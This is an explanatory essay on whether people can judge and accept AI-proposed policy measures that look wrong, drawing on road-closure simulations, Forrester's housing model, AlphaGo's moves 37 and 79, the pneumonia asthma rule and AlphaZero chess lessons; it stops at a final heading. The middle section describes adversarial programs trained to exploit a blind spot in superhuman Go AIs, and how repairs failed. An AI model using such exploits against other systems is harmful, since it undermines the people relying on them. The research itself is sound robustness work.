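# Whether people can understand and accept AI-made policy measures that look bad at first

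## The question and the terms it needs

A counterintuitive measure is a rule, plan or decision that affects many people and looks bad to most of those who first judge it, whether or not it is bad. Closing a street to speed up traffic is one example. In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007) simulated 10,000 cars an hour travelling from Harvard Square to Boston Common on a map of 246 street segments, assuming each driver takes their own quickest route. They then recomputed the journeys with each segment closed in turn. Most closures made the trip slower, but six made it faster. They found seven such streets in London and twelve in New York in the same way.

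*How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yu. E. Nesterov's work, shows why with a smaller network of three points, A, B and C. The direct road from A to C takes 60 minutes. The road from A to B takes 15 minutes and the road from B to C takes 30 when it is empty, so a driver who goes from A to C through B hopes to arrive in 45. Enough drivers try this that a queue builds up between B and C, and it grows until that stretch takes 45 minutes. The detour then takes 60 minutes too, and nobody gains by switching. Drivers going from B to C lose 15 minutes, while A's drivers save nothing. Banning cars from the road between A and B gives B's drivers their 15 minutes back, and A's drivers still need 60.

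The direct effect of a measure is what it does if nobody changes their behaviour, and here that is the loss of a road. The indirect effect is what happens once people respond, and here it outweighs the loss. Still, a resident who opposed all 246 simulated closures in Boston would have been right about the 240 that brought no improvement. Youn and colleagues computed the result for one pair of start and end points, without closing any real streets, and they warn that the streets worth closing would be different for other trips.

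AI matters to this question because a computer can search through far more policy options than a planning office can, and some of what it finds will look wrong. Governments do not yet use AI this way. Qazinform's *Qurultay drafts Kazakhstan's first AI-generated bill* reports that a model built on more than 800,000 legal acts helped draft a bill on children's online safety with over 120 amendments, but deputies went over every proposal, and one insisted that AI "does not determine the content of public policy". Alberta tried AI drafting on a law about whisky, partly because, the minister said, no lives depended on it. Mondaq's *Distilled Law, Part 2*, which reports the Alberta case, finds that most governments use AI for narrow, laborious tasks and keep the judgment for themselves. The systems that propose surprising measures are mostly found in research.

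Suppose, though, that a city's system recommended closing one of those six streets. An overseer, meaning a person with the task and the power to approve, change or reject what an AI system proposes, would face four questions:

1. Can people tell whether the measure is good? The city could close the street for a month and time the journeys, even if nobody knew why they got shorter.
2. Can people understand it? The three-point example takes a few minutes to follow. A closure whose benefit depends on traffic at forty junctions may take much longer, or defeat everyone.
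3. Will they accept it? Drivers might shrug and take another road, or vote the council out.
4. May it bind them if they never understand it? A fine for driving down the closed street is coercion, and the council needs a right to impose it.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the next. A trial could show that the closure works, and the neighbourhood could still be as hostile as before.

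### Understanding, acceptance and the rest

Understanding a measure means grasping why it should work, well enough to predict its effects and to say when it would fail. Someone who understands the ban on the road from A to B can tell that it would do harm at four in the morning. There is no queue then, so the detour does take 45 minutes, and the ban would push A's drivers back onto the 60-minute road without benefiting anyone.

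Acceptance is willingness to let a measure stand and to comply with it. A patient who takes a blood-pressure drug on her doctor's word accepts it without understanding it, while a voter may understand an inheritance tax in detail and vote against it. People can also accept decisions they disagree with, and democracies depend on the losing side of a vote doing so. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on this "losers' consent" with 181 people, all of whom met decisions that went against their stated preferences. An interactive display showed the predicted support for each policy alongside personal experiences of the policy topics, which an AI interviewer had collected. Using the display raised people's trust and their sense that the decision was legitimate. It also improved their understanding of other people's perspectives, which is different from understanding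 how a policy works.

An explanation is an account of why a system recommended something, given to the person who must judge the recommendation or live with it. It is meant to produce understanding, but it can fail. For example, a patient may be able to repeat that her drug relaxes the blood vessels without knowing what would happen if she stopped taking it.

A faithful explanation states what produced the recommendation. For example, a system might recommend closing a clinic because the building costs too much to heat, but justify the closure in a memo about patient safety. Everything in the memo may be true, and it may well convince the council. But if the council fixed the safety problem, the system would still recommend closure, and the council would not know why.

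A system or recommendation is opaque when people cannot follow the reasons behind it. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, distinguishes two causes of opacity: the statistics may be too complex for lay people and often for experts, or a company may keep the workings secret. Unfamiliar concepts can also cause opacity, because people cannot follow even an openly stated reason if they don't understand the concepts it uses.

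A measure can be counterintuitive without being opaque, though the two are easy to confuse. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, imagines an agency that finds a correlation between lorry accidents and drivers' credit scores, certain genetic markers and a family history of alcohol abuse, and then licenses drivers using a published grid of those traits. Drivers could look up their own result, but the grid still looks wrong because nobody can say what a credit score has to do with driving safely. Conversely, a secret formula can produce recommendations that everybody finds sensible.

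Legitimacy is a measure's right to bind people, and perceived legitimacy is the belief that it has this right. The belief can be false, as when townspeople willingly obey a curfew because they wrongly think the mayor had the power to order it. Abiri uses "legitimacy" for the belief, as sociologists do, and argues that even a wholly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy, because performing well does not make people recognise a power as rightful. Political philosophers disagree about what gives a measure the right itself.

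### Why a good measure can look bad

An older case shows several of the reasons at once. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded system dynamics, the practice of simulating organisations and cities as systems of feedback loops. His city model used no machine learning; people wrote down the assumptions and the computer calculated the consequences. Based on the results, he advised American cities to have less low-cost housing. Forrester (1971), in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, argues that cheap housing attracts people who need work while occupying land on which employers could build. More people then compete for fewer jobs, and incomes fall until the area is so poor that people stop moving in.

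Such advice was bound to make a bad impression, whatever its merits. The harm comes first, because demolition happens this year and the new jobs come later, if at all. Forrester held that policies that help within five to ten years usually do damage after ten, that the reverse is also common, and that the short run is "more visible". The benefit is also indirect, because it depends on how employers and migrants respond, just as the gain from closing a street depends on how drivers respond. The people who lose are easy to identify because they live in the buildings, while those who gain are scattered and mostly don't know that they will. Parents in Boston were later furious about a computed school timetable for partly similar reasons. The argument also rests on an unfamiliar concept. Forrester used "too much housing" to mean more than the local economy could support, so a city could have too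 much housing even if people were sleeping four to a room.

There are two other explanations for a bad impression, and both deserve a hearing before anyone blames the public's intuition.

The measure may be a mistake. The Harvard Crimson (1971) reported that Gregory Ingram, a leading critic, found no explicit criteria in Forrester's work for evaluating programmes. It also reported that John Kain of Harvard thought Forrester overstated how strongly housing attracts newcomers, and that others objected to a model of a city without suburbs. If Kain was right, housing attracted too few newcomers to justify demolishing it.

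Or the measure may serve values that the people judging it do not share. *How the Urban Decay Crisis Was Solved* quotes Forrester recalling that an MIT social scientist told him, "I don't care whether you're right or wrong, the results are unacceptable." Forrester took this as a lapse of objectivity. The social scientist may equally have meant that a city should not pull down poor people's homes for the sake of growth, a view someone can hold while accepting all of the model's predictions.

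Explanation can settle a disagreement about facts, but it may only clarify a disagreement about values. Someone who believes that closing a road must always slow traffic need only follow the arithmetic for A, B and C to see otherwise. Tax policy can raise the second kind of disagreement. *The AI Economist* (2020), the first paper on a system of the same name that learns tax rates in a simulated economy, reports that the system's taxes raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11% compared with no taxes. The researchers scored the balance by multiplying equality by productivity, and the taxes scored roughly 31% higher than no taxes. Someone who cares only about total output sees an 11% loss. That person and someone who accepts the researchers' score can agree on every number, but explaining how the system chose its rates will not bring them together, because they disagree about how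 to judge the result.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a dispute is about values or facts. In *The beginning of system dynamics*, Forrester recalls a New York official from Harlem who called the housing advice "immoral" and said that Harlem certainly did not have too much housing. After about five hours of sessions, the same man brought Forrester a report on empty and abandoned housing in every borough. Two years later he told a journalist that Forrester's group had the only solution to the urban problem. His objection had sounded like one about values, but at least part of it rested on a belief about facts. This is Forrester's own account of one man. It also leaves the critics unanswered, since a person can thoroughly understand a model that is wrong.

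### How much a bad first impression should count

In an invented example, an AI system makes 1,000 proposals, of which 900 are good. People are decent but imperfect judges at first sight, so 10% of the good proposals and 70% of the bad ones look bad to them. That makes 160 proposals that look bad, of which 90 (56%) are good and 70 are bad. In a second case, people judge with the same error rates, but the system is worse and only 600 of its 1,000 proposals are good.

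| | 900 of 1,000 good | 600 of 1,000 good |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposals that look bad | 90 | 60 |
| Bad proposals that look bad | 70 | 280 |
| All proposals that look bad | 160 | 340 |
| Share of these that are good | 56% | 18% |
| Bad proposals that look fine | 30 | 120 |

The weight a bad first impression deserves therefore depends on how reliable the system is. If p is the share of all proposals that are good, the share of good ones among those that look bad is 0.1p / (0.1p + 0.7(1 − p)), which exceeds one half when p exceeds 87.5%. An overseer with no other information should side with the first impression when p is below that threshold and with the system when p is above it. The impression is evidence in both cases. With the better system, it raises the chance that a proposal is bad from 10% to 44%, which is ample reason to look again.

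An overseer can reasonably reject a suspicious proposal even if it is probably good. Rejecting all 160 suspicious proposals from the better system blocks 90 good measures and 70 bad ones, which is sensible if a bad measure does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a good one does good. The 30 bad proposals that look fine still get through.

Nobody knows p for real policy. The available evidence about current systems concerns drafting. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, reports that staff in the US Congress use Claude and ChatGPT to write bills, and that congressional lawyers say repairing these bills takes longer than drafting them. This is evidence of poor drafting, but a badly worded bill can contain a sound idea. Even a good overall record would leave doubt, because a system may be much less reliable on strange proposals than on routine ones.

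### Where the strange proposals come from

Many surprising proposals come from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a score for each outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. Over many rounds, it develops a strategy that nobody showed it. The score depends only on results, so a strategy that no expert would try or could explain gets the same score as a familiar one with the same results. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, found a move this way that professionals first thought was a mistake.

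The tax system works on the same principle at two levels. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which four or ten simulated people gather materials, trade and build houses over ten tax years, and learn to do as well for themselves as they can after tax. A simulated government sets the tax rates and learns from the welfare that results. The simulated people find ways to game the tax, so the government has to learn rates that work despite this. In a very simple economy, the system found nearly the same rates as the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which gives the theoretical answer for that case. This is some reason to trust the method. In the more complex economy, it settled on different kinds of tax schedules from those that theory recommends, and in one four-person world these improved the balance of equality and productivity by 12% over Saez's.

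An economist who saw such a schedule might well think it wrong, and the 12% would not be proof that the economist was mistaken, because training rewards a schedule that exploits a quirk of a four-person economy just as much as one that captures how real people respond to taxes. Zheng and colleagues say that their conclusions are not meant for any real economy.

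## A Go move and a hospital rule that both looked wrong

Go is a useful first case for telling a discovery from a mistake because players can finish a game to see how a strange move turns out, while an economist can't run a real economy to its end to test a strange tax schedule. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to enclose territory. A player removes an opponent's group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's laboratory DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and won four. Two of its moves, made three days apart, looked wrong, but one was good and the other was a blunder.

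### Move 37

The good decision was AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. Go teachers had long held that the third and fourth lines from the edge are the best places to claim territory, but AlphaGo played on the fifth. *Game 2 · Move 37*, an online commentary, gives the traditional objection: a stone that high leaves the opponent too much ground underneath but is too low to build influence. The timing was also odd, because AlphaGo abandoned a group of stones in the lower half of the board to play elsewhere, according to Wired's account, quoted in *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016).

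Professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, as Google DeepMind (2026) recalled ten years later. A speaker quoted by Google Arts & Culture said AlphaGo had calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose it. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo and then advised its developers, didn't understand the move at first either, but he said that after about ten seconds he saw how it connected with the rest of the play.

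Most people needed longer. About a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place for AlphaGo, which won the game. The win alone would have been weak evidence that the move was good, because the final score reflects some two hundred moves and a player can win despite a bad one. AlphaGo may have done so in the fifth game that week. It won, but Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told reporters afterward that it seemed to have made "quite a big mistake" early on, DW reported.

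AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) provides better evidence because it tests the move itself instead of the whole game. It analyzed the game with KataGo, a later and stronger program, which would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. But this is still one program's evaluation of another's move, and both programs learned by playing against themselves, so they could share a mistake.

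Human professionals have since changed how they play. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) analysed professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured how strongly the fates of different groups on the board depend on one another. A high value means a player has left many fights unsettled at once. Professionals after 2016 leave more fights unsettled than their predecessors did, which brings them closer to the programs, and the change was sharpest between 2016 and 2019. But the change began after 2008, so AlphaGo cannot have caused all of it. Players also did not simply copy where the programs put their stones, since they now play slightly farther from the edge than before, while a mixed group of tournament programs plays closer to it. Humans still make more errors as the number of unsettled fights grows, while those programs' error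 rates stay low. Professionals seem to have accepted a way of playing that they cannot yet handle as well as the programs do.

### Move 79

By the fourth game, on 13 March, spectators had learned to be careful about calling AlphaGo's moves mistakes. Business Insider's *Humanity's best Go player finally beat Google's DeepMind computer* noted that commentators had wondered all week whether its odd moves were errors, and that they usually weren't.

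AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016). Then Lee played move 78, which the commentators called brilliant, and AlphaGo gave another unusual reply, which this time was a mistake. AlphaGo never recovered and resigned after move 180.

WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports Hassabis's explanation that AlphaGo put its chance of winning at around 70% when it made its error at move 79, and that the estimate "dived" only at move 87. An overseer who checked the estimate at move 79 would have been reassured.

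How rare a move was didn't show whether it was good, either. Google put the chance of a human playing Lee's move 78 at one in ten thousand, the same as for move 37. The number measures how far a move departs from habit, and both very good and very bad moves can do that. AlphaGo's record didn't help at this point. A spectator who reasoned that its strange moves had usually been sound would have trusted move 79. That trust would have been mistaken, though it was as reasonable as siding with the more reliable system in the invented example of 1,000 proposals.

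People also overrated Lee's move 78, which worked because AlphaGo answered it badly. Michael Redmond, the English-language commentator, said that the move "enabled him to win". But when AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) gave the position to KataGo, a stronger program, KataGo kept a comfortable lead.

### Stronger programs that lose to an amateur

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that blunders like move 79 don't disappear as programs improve. They trained a program purely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The attacker played repeatedly against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own side of those games, so it became good at exploiting KataGo without becoming good at Go.

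In the main test, KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players. Human amateurs beat the attacker, but it won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo. When KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which takes over an hour on an expensive home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

The weakness is that KataGo treats a large ring-shaped group of its own stones as safe until the opponent is about to capture it. In a typical lost game, it put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and that estimate often collapsed just one move before the capture. AlphaGo's 70% estimate at move 79 was a milder case of the same problem.

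People can use the weakness without a computer. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), a plain-language account of the research, reports that Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the team, beat KataGo after studying the attacker's games. Wang and colleagues report that he went on to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked copy of KataGo on a public server. He even won after giving it nine free stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

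Other players used the same idea against several other leading programs. Programs that learn in similar ways can make the same mistakes, so KataGo's favorable evaluation of move 37 is weaker evidence for the move. Fan Hui's ten seconds of thought are stronger evidence than they first seemed, because a human reading of the position does not share the programs' common weakness.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it for practice and analysis. As far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the flaw before they looked for it. Years of good results in ordinary games had not revealed it, because ordinary opponents don't play that way.

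Repairing the flaw turned out to be hard. In December 2022 KataGo's developers began to include ring positions in its training, and the original attacker almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired version, and it won 47% of games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs and trained new attackers against each. They let the repaired programs examine 65,536 positions per move:

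| Repair | Games a new attacker won |
|---|---|
| More training on ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

After the first two repairs, the programs coped well with attacks they had already met, and new attacks took more computing to find or won less often. Most of the successful new attacks were still variations on the ring, with differences so subtle that people find them about equally easy to defend against. A novice can learn the defence from a short explanation, but a program that beats every professional fails to apply it from one ring to another. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays opponents like itself has little reason to explore what a very different opponent might do. They expect real-world applications to be harder to protect than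 Go.

*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) supports part of this with a result from a card game. Programs that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The researchers did only one such training run for each program, so luck may have affected the size of the gap. Still, head-to-head play alone would not have revealed the difference.

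### The asthma rule

In the hospital case, which is older, the people who thought the machine was wrong were right. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s research project that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of the systems produced rules that people could read, including a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than those without.

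Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so the rule looked absurd to anyone with medical knowledge. It was nevertheless a true description of the records, for the following reason:

1. Doctors knew that asthmatics with pneumonia were in danger, and they usually sent them straight to intensive care. Asthmatics also tend to seek help sooner, as Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds.
2. The care worked so well that fewer of them died than among pneumonia patients in general.
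3. The model received 46 facts about each patient, such as age, temperature, blood tests and other illnesses. Whether the patient went to intensive care was not among them.
4. Since the model had no information about the treatment, it attributed the good results to the asthma.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 asthmatics with pneumonia would die as outpatients, but only 5 die in intensive care. About 11 of every 100 patients in the real data died, so the records would show asthmatics dying at less than half the average rate. A system that relied on those records would classify asthmatics as low-risk and send them home. Fifteen more of every 100 asthmatics would then die, because they would no longer get the intensive care that had kept their death rate low.

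Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired model is a good one for a health insurer. An insurer wants to know how many asthmatics will die under the care they now get, which can be predicted from the records. But a hospital deciding whom to admit wants to know how many would die if it changed their care, and the records don't contain that information.

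The researchers found the error because they could read the rule. The project's most accurate systems were neural networks, whose reasoning nobody could read. On one set of patients, the networks scored 0.86 at telling patients who died from those who survived, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, scored 0.77. The networks had almost certainly learned the asthma pattern too. The team could have corrected that, for instance by withholding the asthma information, but chose logistic regression because the networks might have learned similar errors that no one had noticed. For example, if pregnant women also received especially careful treatment, a network might recommend sending them home.

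Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data on 14,199 of the 1990s patients with a model that was both readable and accurate. It gives each fact about a patient a score, adds up the scores (along with a few for pairs of facts, such as age and cancer), and turns the total S into a probability of death, 1 / (1 + e^(−S)). A doctor can look at a separate graph of the scores for each fact. The asthma graph again showed a lower risk, and the researchers could set that score to zero or redraw the graph. Being readable did not make the model less accurate on these data. It scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a less readable method.

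The graphs also showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed. The researchers suspect the same cause, early and aggressive care, but say that it needs investigation. They are less sure why risk jumps at 67, perhaps because people had recently retired and their insurance or habits had changed, and again at 86, perhaps because doctors treated the very old differently or by chance. Reading the model raises such questions, but answering them requires knowledge of the hospital. A reader who didn't know where doctors send asthmatics could not have explained the rule by studying it, and might have decided that asthma medicine protects the lungs.

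### Which of these checks a public policy allows

People used the final score and the replays to settle whether AlphaGo's moves were good, and their knowledge of how the data arose to settle whether the asthma rule was sound. Policymakers have all three kinds of evidence, but in weaker forms.

The rules of Go define winning before anyone plays. A trial street closure can be judged almost as clearly if drivers agree that shorter journeys are better, but no result can settle how a tax should balance equality against output. Policy results also arrive slowly. Spectators saw the point of move 37 about a hundred moves later, but a housing policy may take ten years to show its effects, and by then interest rates and the population have changed too.

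Even a clear and quick score can mislead. Death or survival is a clear outcome, and the pneumonia models predicted it well for patients they had not seen before, despite the asthma error. The error didn't hurt their scores because doctors had given the new patients with asthma the same special care. A city that tests a system only on how well it predicts past records can miss a similar error, so the test has to measure what happens when the city changes something.

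Anyone can set a Go board back to move 36 and try a different continuation, but nobody can reset a city to try a different policy. The nearest substitute is to try a measure in some places and not in others. That is easy enough for parking charges but much harder for a pension reform, and sometimes it is wrong. Caruana and colleagues note that varying patients' care just to get cleaner data is usually unethical. A simulation can be rerun as often as anyone wants, but every run depends on the assumptions its builders put in. The dispute over Forrester's advice on housing was largely about such assumptions.

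Asking how the data arose is the check that carries over best. Suppose a city's system recommends fewer fire inspections for old warehouses because they have had fewer fires than modern ones. Old warehouses might, surprisingly, be safer. But if inspectors have been visiting them every month because they consider them dangerous, the inspections have kept the number of fires low, and cutting them would lead to more fires. The overseer could find this out by asking the fire service, without understanding the system's calculations.

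People will also search a tax schedule for weaknesses, as the attackers did in Go. A schedule that held up against simulated taxpayers may still fail when an accountant tries something they never did. A government can hire people to look for such gaps before a measure takes effect. They don't need to be able to design a better tax, since the program that beat KataGo could not beat an amateur. But fixing the gaps they find may leave similar ones open, as happened with each of the repaired Go programs.

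## Chess grandmasters learning from AlphaZero

Go players came to understand move 37 by seeing how the rest of the game unfolded. Learning a machine's idea well enough to use it in a new position is harder. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four of the world's best chess players could do this with ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games.

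### Knowledge that only the machine has

The study represents chess knowledge as two overlapping circles, H for human knowledge and M for machine knowledge. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had already shown that the overlap is substantial by finding many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. Some knowledge is held only by humans. Schut and colleagues looked for the part of M that lies outside H, written M − H, and they give move 37 as an example from Go.

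A program could beat people without any such knowledge, by calculating further ahead with ideas that everyone shares, and then people would have nothing to learn from it. So the researchers first looked for signs that M − H contains something. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and counted the independent patterns each set produced. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 and the grandmasters' games 7,857. The count doesn't show whether the extra patterns are useful in chess, but it helped the researchers decide which layers to search.

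In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar hint in a different chess network. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers that make it play so well.

### From the network to a puzzle

AlphaZero turns each position into long lists of numbers, called activations, and it also looks ahead by comparing possible sequences of moves. Schut and colleagues went from these to chess puzzles in four steps:

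1. **Find a vector.** They collected positions on which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed. The stronger version was 75 rating points ahead, which means it should score about 61% against the weaker one, so whatever separated them was something AlphaZero had learned late. They then compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with worse sequences it had considered. A concept is a list of weights, one per activation, that gives a higher total along the preferred sequence than along the worse ones at every step (or a lower total, if the plan is to avoid something). Suppose three activations read 5, 2 and 7 on the preferred sequence and 1, 2 and 7 on a worse one. Only the first tells them apart, so the weights 1, 0 and 0 will do. Many lists of weights usually work, and the researchers took the one with the smallest total size, which tends to set most weights to zero. Mathematicians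 call such a list a sparse vector.
2. **Keep what another AI can learn.** A vector may describe a quirk of a single position. To rule this out, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions where the concept applied. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. It improved more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
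3. **Keep what human games lack.** They tried to rebuild each remaining vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and then from patterns in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. That removed another 27.1%, which leaves about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.
4. **Choose the positions.** Any position where the same vector separates AlphaZero's preferred sequence from a worse one can serve as an example of the concept. The position became the puzzle, and AlphaZero's move became the answer.

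The third step compares games, which is not quite the same as comparing knowledge, because a grandmaster may know an idea but almost never get the chance to play it. The researchers also accept that a concept can be new because of how it combines ideas, even when players already know all the ideas in it.

### Thirteen puzzles solved, then twenty-four

All four grandmasters hold or have held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two players worked on the same one. In the first phase, they solved four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the move sequences AlphaZero had calculated, but without a name for the concept or an explanation in words. In the third, they tried four new puzzles per concept.

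| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The percentages come from the 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues. The journal version gives the last result as 7 of 15, but its reported 6-point gain only fits a total of 16.

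All four grandmasters improved, though one improved by only a single puzzle, and together they solved just 11 more puzzles out of 52 after the lessons. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If the lessons had no effect and each of the ten scores that changed was equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would rise about once in 18 tries. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain per concept is statistically significant, but call the study only a proof of concept.

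### A queen for a knight and a bishop

In one of the puzzles, White has to decide where to put a bishop on move nine. The grandmaster put it on e3, following the usual advice to bring pieces out and control the centre. AlphaZero put it on g5. Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3 anyway, so going to g5 first looks like a detour.

The retreat is meant to lure Black's pawn to h6, where it leaves the king less safe. Three moves after retreating, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop. Players value a queen at nine points and the other two pieces at six together, and a basic principle of chess is to avoid such trades. Players sometimes give up a queen for a quick attack, but here White just keeps bringing out pieces. AlphaZero calculates that White is better if the pawn is on h6 and lost if it isn't.

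The grandmaster called the bishop move "clever". In another puzzle for the same concept, White eventually pushes a pawn that shelters its own king. The grandmaster explained the purpose of AlphaZero's first move but called the pawn push "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

The pawn on h6 shows how much there is to learn. A player who concluded that a knight and a bishop are worth a queen would lose a lot of games. As with the road ban, understanding the plan includes knowing when it would fail. The third phase tested only part of this understanding, because every puzzle came from a position where the concept applied, so none tested whether players would avoid using it where it didn't work.

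### What the scores can bear

The study had no control group of grandmasters. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a player might start looking for stranger moves, and that alone could raise the score. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it less likely with players who look for unusual ideas all the time. A second group that studied random AlphaZero positions could have shown whether this explained the improvement. The researchers ran this comparison for the AI student in step 2, but four world-class players were too few to split into two groups.

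"Solved" also means that the player chose AlphaZero's move, so an equally good alternative would have counted as wrong. The researchers note that AlphaZero searches for the best possible play, while people often look for moves that will trouble a tired opponent. The scores therefore measure how well the players predicted AlphaZero's moves. In chess, that is probably close to measuring how well they found good moves, though AlphaZero may misjudge some positions, as KataGo misjudges rings of stones in Go.

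Schut and colleagues report in the preprint that grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then chose a wrong one. The researchers attributed this to overthinking. These players considered the right move and rejected it, like an overseer who rejects a good proposal that looks bad.

The researchers chose players from the top 0.004% because they suspected that only people at the edge of human knowledge could learn something beyond it. They say that others might need a different kind of teaching.

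### How human Go changed after AlphaGo

Go provides a much larger sample. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017 and said computers had shown humans to be "completely wrong". He accepted after one match that the program's judgment was better than his, but professionals took longer to improve their own play.

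*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) scored 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made in the first 60 moves of their games between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the Go program KataGo compared the player's chance of winning after it with the chance after the best move the program could find, and a smaller difference gave a higher score. Scores were almost flat for 66 years and then rose clearly after 2016 and 2017.

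Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, moves that departed from a known sequence scored 0.61 points lower on average than other moves. Afterwards, these new moves improved by 1.11 points and the others by 0.60, which narrowed the gap to 0.10 points.

Some of this was copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human players and such programs choose the same move. But Shin and colleagues found that copying cannot explain all of the improvement. The 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice also got better. Players improved after the twentieth move too, by which point 99% of games have reached a sequence nobody had played before, and in their replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line. Memorised moves alone would not have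 helped them in those positions.

KataGo judges the moves here, but professionals also train with it, so part of the rise may reflect players choosing moves like KataGo's rather than better moves. Still, *Computers and chess masters*, a review, describes a natural experiment in which Go players serving in the Korean army, who could not use the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did. The review also reports that the improvement began when a free program came out in early 2017, and that younger players gained more than older ones. Everybody had already been able to watch AlphaGo win in 2016, so the improvement seems to have come from consulting a program about their own positions as often as they liked. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that amateurs who study with such programs have noticeably improved as well.

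### A counterintuitive strategy for ordinary people

An experiment with 1,155 members of the public extends the evidence beyond board games, but only to an abstract puzzle. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, paid people to collect points by making ten moves through a network of linked dots. Taking the largest immediate reward each time earned at most 200 points per move, or 2,000 in total. A player who first accepted three losses of 50 could reach links worth 400 and earn up to 2,650. Because people avoid losses, only one participant in 600 in the human-only groups discovered this strategy.

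The researchers arranged participants in chains of five generations, and each newcomer chose a player from the previous generation to learn from, knowing that player's average score. In 15 of the 30 chains, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines that had learned to take the early losses. Newcomers did not know which players were machines, but 90% of those who could choose one did so, because the machines scored highest. The strategy survived to the last generation in nine of these 15 chains. In each generation after the first, roughly 30% to 50% of the players in these chains could describe the strategy in writing.

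This study has the control group that the chess study lacks. Like Forrester's housing advice, its strategy is counterintuitive because the harm comes first. But the researchers had to tune the task, because in pilot versions people either discovered the strategy without help or found it too complicated to pass on. The researchers also discarded the 9% of networks in which taking the best immediate reward did better than seeking losses, so participants never had to notice when early losses were a bad idea.

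Machine discoveries outside games do not always become human knowledge. Brinkmann and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can. It has not so far given people a new intuition for how proteins fold.

### From puzzles to policy

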